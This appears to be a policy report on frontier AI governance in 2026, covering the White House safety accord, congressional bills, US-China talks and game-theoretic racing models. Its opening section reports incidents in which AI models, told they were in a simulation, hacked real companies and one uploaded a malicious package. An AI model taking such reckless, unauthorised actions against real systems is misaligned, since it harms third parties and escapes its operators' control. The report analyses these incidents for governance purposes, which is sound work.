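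Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

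The configuration mistake explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it kept attacking them. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it. The incidents were a limited loss of control because the models took serious actions their operators did not want and did not stop in time, though they were not rebelling. Engineers will make configuration mistakes again, so it matters whether a model stops when it sees signs that a target is real.

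OpenAI may have had some warning. The New York Times found that its executives had dismissed safety concerns from staff months before the first break-ins, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Some developers now wanted to slow frontier development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most prominent advocate of doing so. On 28 September OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times'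 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

In September 2026, more than half the public and the heads of some leading developers supported slowing AI development. This gave Trump an unusually good opportunity to require a slowdown, since governments often hesitate to restrain an industry because companies and voters would object.

### The accord of 29 September

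Trump invited more than 30 technology executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September. He and six of them signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

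Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended. Both companies develop their own models, and Microsoft also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The idea came from one of the companies. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. He discussed it there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape.

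webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
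- an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from these teams and auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

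The first promise covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that are still in testing, as those behind the break-ins were. It is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, whose research exemption complicates the European Commission's inquiries into the same incidents. The outside audits and board committees go beyond what companies promised the White House in 2023.

In other ways the accord commits companies to less than earlier agreements did. Five of the six signatories had promised in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The accord has no thresholds and does not mention withholding a model. Auditors report to the company's board, not to the government or the public, and a company does not have to tell anyone outside if a model escapes. The companies were already taking, or had already committed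 to, some of the promised measures, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish companies that failed to comply. But he also said voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

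The signatories and their allies also disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei called it "a start" and said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

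### Trump's reasons

Trump justified relying on self-policing by saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Developers do know their own systems best, but American and British government testers had been examining frontier models before release since 2024, and his June order had asked for more such access.

He also expected law enforcement to deal with misuse, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who used AI for harm (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That could deter criminals, but no criminal was behind the summer's break-ins. The models carried them out during their developers' own tests, so preventing more break-ins like these depends on how companies train and contain their models.

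Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth. "We can't stifle it," he said, "and we're leading by a lot." He treated the lead as a reason to keep going rather than as time to work on safety, as he had in May when he postponed his order on model reviews. He also cited the lead as a reason to limit cooperation with China.

These remarks bear directly on how a government with a lead in AI might behave, because Trump heads the government closest to having one. However, they are only statements, made at the launch of a government chatbot five weeks before midterm elections. He was also describing a lead of months, held by companies, and a president with a secure two-year lead might listen to different advice. His actions that day matched his words, since he asked the companies for nothing that would slow them down.

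On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. He also asked Congress to write the term into law. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans. Using it for every AI system could make it harder to write rules or clear warnings about the most dangerous ones.

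### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump announced a task force to bring together the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. Carter reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) that the members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

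The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It began by asking the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas, which *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The June order's definition of a covered frontier model had left out the kind of behaviour behind the break-ins, but the last of these areas could include it.

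Curi describes competing factions within the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition. Michael, who wrote the case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is one of the task force's three vice chairs, so the company now has to discuss its safety promises with him.

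Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, is a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal government's personnel office. He told Curi that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win. He said the committee has explicit orders that nothing can bottleneck innovation and that America must stay ahead while finding a safe path forward. A committee with those orders can recommend better tests or clearer responsibilities, but would find it hard to recommend that anyone slow down.

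Kupor also argued that rigid laws could become obsolete almost immediately. That is a good reason not to write a particular hacking test into a statute, because a harder one would probably be needed within months. It is a weaker objection to letting a regulator choose and update the tests.

### Could securities law enforce the accord?

Kupor and other officials believe the accord is stronger than it looks because outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, which protects investors. In their view, these consequences rival traditional government oversight.

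Kupor is right that audits make it riskier for a company to lie about safety. Suppose an auditor tells the board of a listed developer in March that its test environments are insecure. In April the company assures investors that independent auditors have confirmed its controls. In May one of its models breaks into a bank, and the company's shares fall by a fifth. Shareholders could sue for fraud, and the SEC could bring its own case. The March report, which might not have existed without the accord, would help to prove that directors knew the April statement was false.

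But the main federal rule against securities fraud, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits deceiving investors, not dangerous tests or releases. If the company in the example had said nothing about its controls, a fraud claim would be much harder to win. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

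Disclosing a risk can also protect a company. According to Basu, Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who bought shares after reading this could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the risk, and Anthropic could keep taking it.

Another limit of securities law is that it protects investors rather than the people a model harms. If a model caused $10 billion of damage to hospitals and banks but reduced its developer's market value by only $1 billion, the shareholders' claims would depend on their own losses, and the hospitals and banks would have no claim under Rule 10b-5 for that damage. OpenAI, whose models caused the best-known incident, was still private and had postponed its stock market listing. The fraud rules also apply to private share sales, but private companies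 normally don't have to publish the regular reports that listed companies do.

State corporate law comes closer to what Kupor has in mind. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. The reports promised in the accord would give shareholders better evidence of such warnings. But shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is difficult, and any damages normally go to the company. The accord also lets each company and its auditor decide the scope of the audit, and lawyers may advise companies to keep it narrow because a critical report could later become evidence against them.

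Lawsuits by people harmed by AI systems would put more direct pressure on developers. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which alleges that OpenAI violated a California law against hacking. The plaintiffs argue that it is not enough of a defence to say the incident was autonomous. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to contain their models, regardless of what they have told investors.

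### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
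| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

The dates improve the accord because outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. They also show that the task force followed up on the promises within about two months of its creation. The White House had no system for following up on the 2023 commitments. But the last promise is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

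The companies set no deadline for auditors to finish their work, for fixing the problems auditors find or for publishing any results. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, then adopt its internal standards and hold its board review on 31 January. Its directors would then review compliance before the auditor had time to test the new standards.

The standards are "internal", so each company can decide what counts as adequate. One might require its hacking tests to be physically disconnected from the internet, while another might accept software that blocks most connections. Both could meet the January deadline, although the first arrangement would be much harder for a model to escape.

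### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would give the government more power than the accord does. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

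| Proposal | Power over releases | Other main features | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version put forward, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release | Evaluations by the new regulator's system | Put forward, not law |
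| SAFE AI Act | Government could block a dangerous model | Evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would matter most when the regulator was slow or short of staff, because a developer would have to wait until officials had finished examining its model. If officials only had the power to block dangerous models, they would have to identify the danger and act in time. Requiring approval is safer if a single release could do great harm, but it could also delay many harmless models, and companies would have reason to press for quick decisions.

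The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model without setting binding standards for developers to meet beforehand. This would give officials flexibility as the technology changed, but developers would know less about how to avoid a ban.

The SAFE AI Act addresses the break-ins most directly. Government evaluators inside companies could examine models during development, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If it imposed those limits on world-leading companies, it would give up some of the country's lead for the sake of safety, which no American measure since 2023 has clearly done.

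Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, however. At the AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would meanwhile grow by a factor of

2<sup>18/4.7</sup> ≈ 14.

A company inspection that began then would involve models far more capable than those that escaped in 2026. Some delay is unavoidable because a new regulator needs to hire experts and write rules. But Congress could bring simpler duties, such as reporting escapes, into force much sooner.

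None of the proposals was likely to become law soon. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. Any bill that has not passed when the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

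## Talks between governments, 2024 to 2026

Opponents of laws that would slow American AI developers often object that such laws would not bind Chinese ones. An international agreement could address that objection. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, governments kept meeting at large summits, but these dealt less and less with catastrophic risk. American and Chinese officials also began direct talks on AI.

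### Paris and Delhi

France and India chaired the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed its statement, including China and the European Union. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Most of the statement concerns matters such as access to AI, jobs and energy use. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, and it contains no shared thresholds for severe risks, which ministers in Seoul had agreed to work on before the Paris summit.

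The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. That was a fair description of the text, though some critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to the Trump administration.

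India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain both signed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 others. It calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and favours voluntary measures led by industry. Like the Paris statement, it does not discuss catastrophic misuse or loss of control. During the summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was consistent with that position because it required nothing of his government.

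The Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had warned of catastrophic harm. The change is partly due to who attended. Most countries do not build frontier models, and a host such as India has good reason to ask who will benefit from them. But the governments that could restrain the leading developers also attended, and they did not agree on limits at either summit.

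### The network of testing institutes

Cooperation between technical staff lasted better. In November 2024 the US AISI hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China.

For their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters for any future agreement based on test scores. Two governments that agree to hold back models that pass a certain score on a hacking test could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one allows ten attempts at each task and the other allows only one. Later exercises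 covered AI agents, including the risks of fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

The network continued after American policy changed in 2025, and that December it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name, like those of the American and British institutes, leaves out the word "safety". Members can compare methods and run tests together, but the network has no power over the release of any model.

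### American and Chinese talks before 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

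Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to follow, so China's agreement was new. However, neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted, and they set up no way to check each other's compliance. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI did not repeat the equivalent American rule from 2024.

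Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce in their trade war. According to the Chinese account, Xi mentioned AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the leaders announced no agreement on its risks. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported a declaration on responsible military AI, but the United States and China declined to sign it.

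### The summits of 2026

The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May. He and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks instead of diplomats and science officials, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The trade teams already met often, so their channel was more stable. But the Fudan analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade matters such as export controls, which could make safety one more item to bargain over.

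The first talks took place on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents. At the end of the visit, both governments announced the channel and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued it for setting up groups that could stop problems from escalating. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

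Trump soon made clear that he did not want to go much further. During Xi's visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When he announced the American companies' safety accord on 29 September, he cited the country's lead as a reason to limit cooperation with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasted this with the progress he and Xi had made days earlier.

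Bessent was more willing to cooperate. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two governments, while still competing, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement.

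The table sets the two governments' accounts side by side. The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
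| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in military decisions | No agreement mentioned |
| Human control in general (November) | "Other safeguards", not specified | Xi said AI must always remain "under human control" |

The difference in names is trivial, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference over military AI is more serious. Without a shared text, it is hard to know what either leader accepted. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have read a specific promise into Xi's usual language about human control.

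Bessent's own descriptions also varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would seem to forbid a warship's defences from automatically shooting down an incoming missile, while the second would probably allow it because that is not a major operation. The second would also let a commander approve an attack and leave AI to choose the individual targets. Neither government is known to want AI to start a major operation by itself, so a promise that ruled out only that would require little restraint.

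*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. Bessent's remarks and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen give no rules for the incident channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### China's rival proposals

China has also tried to create international bodies in which it would have more influence. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The nonbinding plan supports international cooperation on computing infrastructure, open-source AI, technical standards and help for developing countries. Its safety proposals include risk assessment, sharing information about threats, and emergency response, but not a limit on model capabilities.

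Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea to other Pacific leaders that autumn. At the next Shanghai conference, on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships give China a sizeable group of supporters, but an organisation without the United States could not settle limits on frontier models, because American companies build the strongest ones.

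The United States has also been gathering partners, and in November 2026 it signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about the agreement three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, *The Two Sides Remain in Communication on the Leaders' Meeting*, 2026). China has made this complaint since Xi's 2023 initiative. The complaint is more persuasive when American export controls are holding back Chinese developers, though China's own partnerships are also a way of gaining influence.

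### Why limits are hard to agree

A limit on frontier AI would require the United States and China each to believe that the other was obeying it. Suppose they banned any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and China secretly built a cluster of 100,000 H200 chips to break the ban. At 40% utilisation, or about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, the run would take about 290 days. The site would need roughly 100 megawatts of electricity, and American intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it. A cluster a tenth as large would be easier to hide, but the run would take almost eight years.

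A known data centre is a harder problem, because a company might have a million such chips for serving its customers and quietly use them for training instead. At the same efficiency, it could finish the forbidden run in 29 days. Inspectors outside could see the building and estimate its power use, but they could not easily tell what the chips were calculating. They would need access to computer records or monitoring devices on the chips. Both governments would worry that inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets. The governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved.

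Limits on deployment are even harder to verify. Once a model exists, a government can copy it to a classified network without building anything visible. An inspector who found a human at every screen in a command centre would not know whether those officers examined the AI's recommendations or approved each one within seconds. The nuclear promise of 2024 and the reported military promise of 2026 both have this weakness.

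The leading country has the most to lose if the other side cheats. The United States currently leads by roughly three to eight months in public models, so if China ignored a six-month joint pause, the United States would end up between three months behind and two months ahead. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead. Trump has nevertheless treated the lead as a reason to cooperate less. Bessent has likewise said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

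China has a different worry because its models are behind. If both governments froze the training of more capable models today, American companies would keep their better models, and China would have promised not to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, because it recognises only the five states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. China is one of the five, so its leaders know the value of being among the states such a treaty favours.

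Chinese suspicion extends beyond formal limits to the talks themselves. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators claimed that Washington sought the 2026 talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI. American conduct has given them some reason for suspicion. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls remained after it (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The restrictions may be justified as a way to protect the American lead, but they make it harder to persuade Beijing that a proposed limit is about safety.

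Imposing the same duties on every new model might avoid part of this problem. *What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies, and requiring tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons would not stop the country that is behind from catching up. Chinese regulators already get access to public chatbots before release, and American officials reviewed several frontier models in 2026. The two governments could begin by adding some of the same tests to these procedures. They would still have to trust each other's results, and tests at release would not prevent a model from escaping during training.

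### What an incident channel could do

An incident channel requires much less trust. Suppose an American company's model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators trace the attack to computers in the United States and suspect the American government. An American official calls to explain the accident, list the computers involved and describe how to block the model. The bank can check most of this for itself and stop the attack sooner, and Chinese leaders have less reason to retaliate. Neither country has to reveal its best model or slow its research.

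The example resembles the break-ins that American developers disclosed in 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Past crises support their argument. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A telephone line is of little use if officials refuse calls as a form of protest. Regular technical exchanges would give staff on both sides some practice and make a call less politically charged.

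A government could also abuse the channel by blaming an escaped model for its own deliberate attack on the other's computers. The victim would need technical evidence as well as an apology, and might remain suspicious even when the explanation was true. But countries can already deny responsibility for cyberattacks, so the channel would not create this problem. A false explanation would also give the victim more details to check.

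As Berkowitz notes, the governments have not said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification should contain. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will the China-US AI Dialogue in November Discuss?*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide what they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report it. The definitions and deadlines would make the channel much more useful. Penalties would be harder to agree on, because one side would first have to prove that the other had concealed something.

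Either government might also fail to report an incident because it had not heard about it. Neither the American companies' accord nor the Chinese plans announced in November require developers to report escapes. Each government could fix this by requiring its developers to report escapes promptly, without waiting for the other.

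## Does a lead make a government more careful? Theory and the record

A government far ahead of its rivals can go slowly without being overtaken, which is the main theoretical reason to expect it to be careful. The lead it needs depends on what its rivals would do if it slowed down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works this out in a simple model that many later models build on.

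### The racing model

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

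Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader when

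*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants its own AI to be safe, so it takes as many precautions as it can without provoking this:

*s* = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The runner-up could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it.

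| Lead *D* | Leader's safety if *e* = 1 | Leader's safety if *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody knows how long that is in practice. If full precautions took two years, a lead of 0.2 would be about five months, which is within the range of the current American lead in public models. Under the same assumption, the leader could take full precautions with a lead of two years if enmity were 1, or about ten months if it were 0.4.

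Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but their formula depends only on the runner-up's enmity. A leader that frightens its rival therefore has less room to be careful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether a country could reassure others by committing to restraint, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Current training methods do not reliably make models obey such rules, and other countries would need a way to check that the country was keeping its commitment.

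### Where governments differ from the model

The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety because it wants nothing except to win safely. Whether a government would do the same is the question at issue, so the model cannot answer it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives states a different aim. A state's security is

*m*<sub>own</sub> − *ψm*<sub>rival</sub>,

where *m* is AI capability and *ψ* measures how much the state minds its rival's capability. An extra unit of capability is worth the same to this state however far ahead it is, so no lead is ever long enough for it to stop racing.

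Governments also differ from the teams because companies currently choose most of the precautions and officials disagree about how large the risk is. A government that thinks the risk is tiny will take few precautions even with a secure lead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. In the model, a catastrophe can harm a state more than winning would benefit it. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear each other more than catastrophe, both race. In some cases, pausing suits both only if each trusts the other to pause too. In others, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

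In that last case, the leader's caution may not make the world safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the effects of restraint with a model of the United States and China. In the model, a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because the follower benefits less from the leader's discoveries as it catches up. But if the follower keeps racing, some precautions increase the overall risk of catastrophe even though they reduce the risk that the leader causes one.

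Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the best AI is ahead of it. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate *k*. If they stay level with safety research, profits grow at *gk* and there is no risk. Starting level with it, racing is worse for both when the risk of disaster, averaged in a suitable way over the race, exceeds

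(1 − *g*)*k*.

For example, if profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both hold back, racing is worse once the risk is above about 5% a year. Even then, each firm might race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. A government that counted its citizens' lives as well as profits should prefer restraint at a lower level of risk than the firms would.

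The two models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals makes disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 83% if every team knows them all. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Their result probably fits governments better, since governments can watch each other and respond over several years. That is a reason to share test results, even though a government might use them to judge how little caution it can get away with.

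A government can also impose the same limit on every developer in its country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. If they race without a limit, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they devote to research extends this to 69 months and reduces the risk to about 4%. The starting figures come from a scenario, not from data, so the difference between the outcomes is more informative than the percentages. If only one company slows down, the effect is much smaller, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan concludes that the September 2026 White House accord will not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed.

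Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for commercial leadership if the risk at full speed is 75%, or 44% if it is 25%. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the harm it might cause. By analogy, a secure lead would remove much of a government's reason to race, but the government might still give too little weight to harm in other countries.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that being ahead makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and added to the risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, but raising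 it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

They then looked for other patterns and found that, after a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. In another version, the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice, so a player who had gained a lead by taking risks might continue to take them. The experiment is weak evidence about governments because the players risked only their own winnings and did not answer to voters or generals.

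### Arguments about a government in the lead

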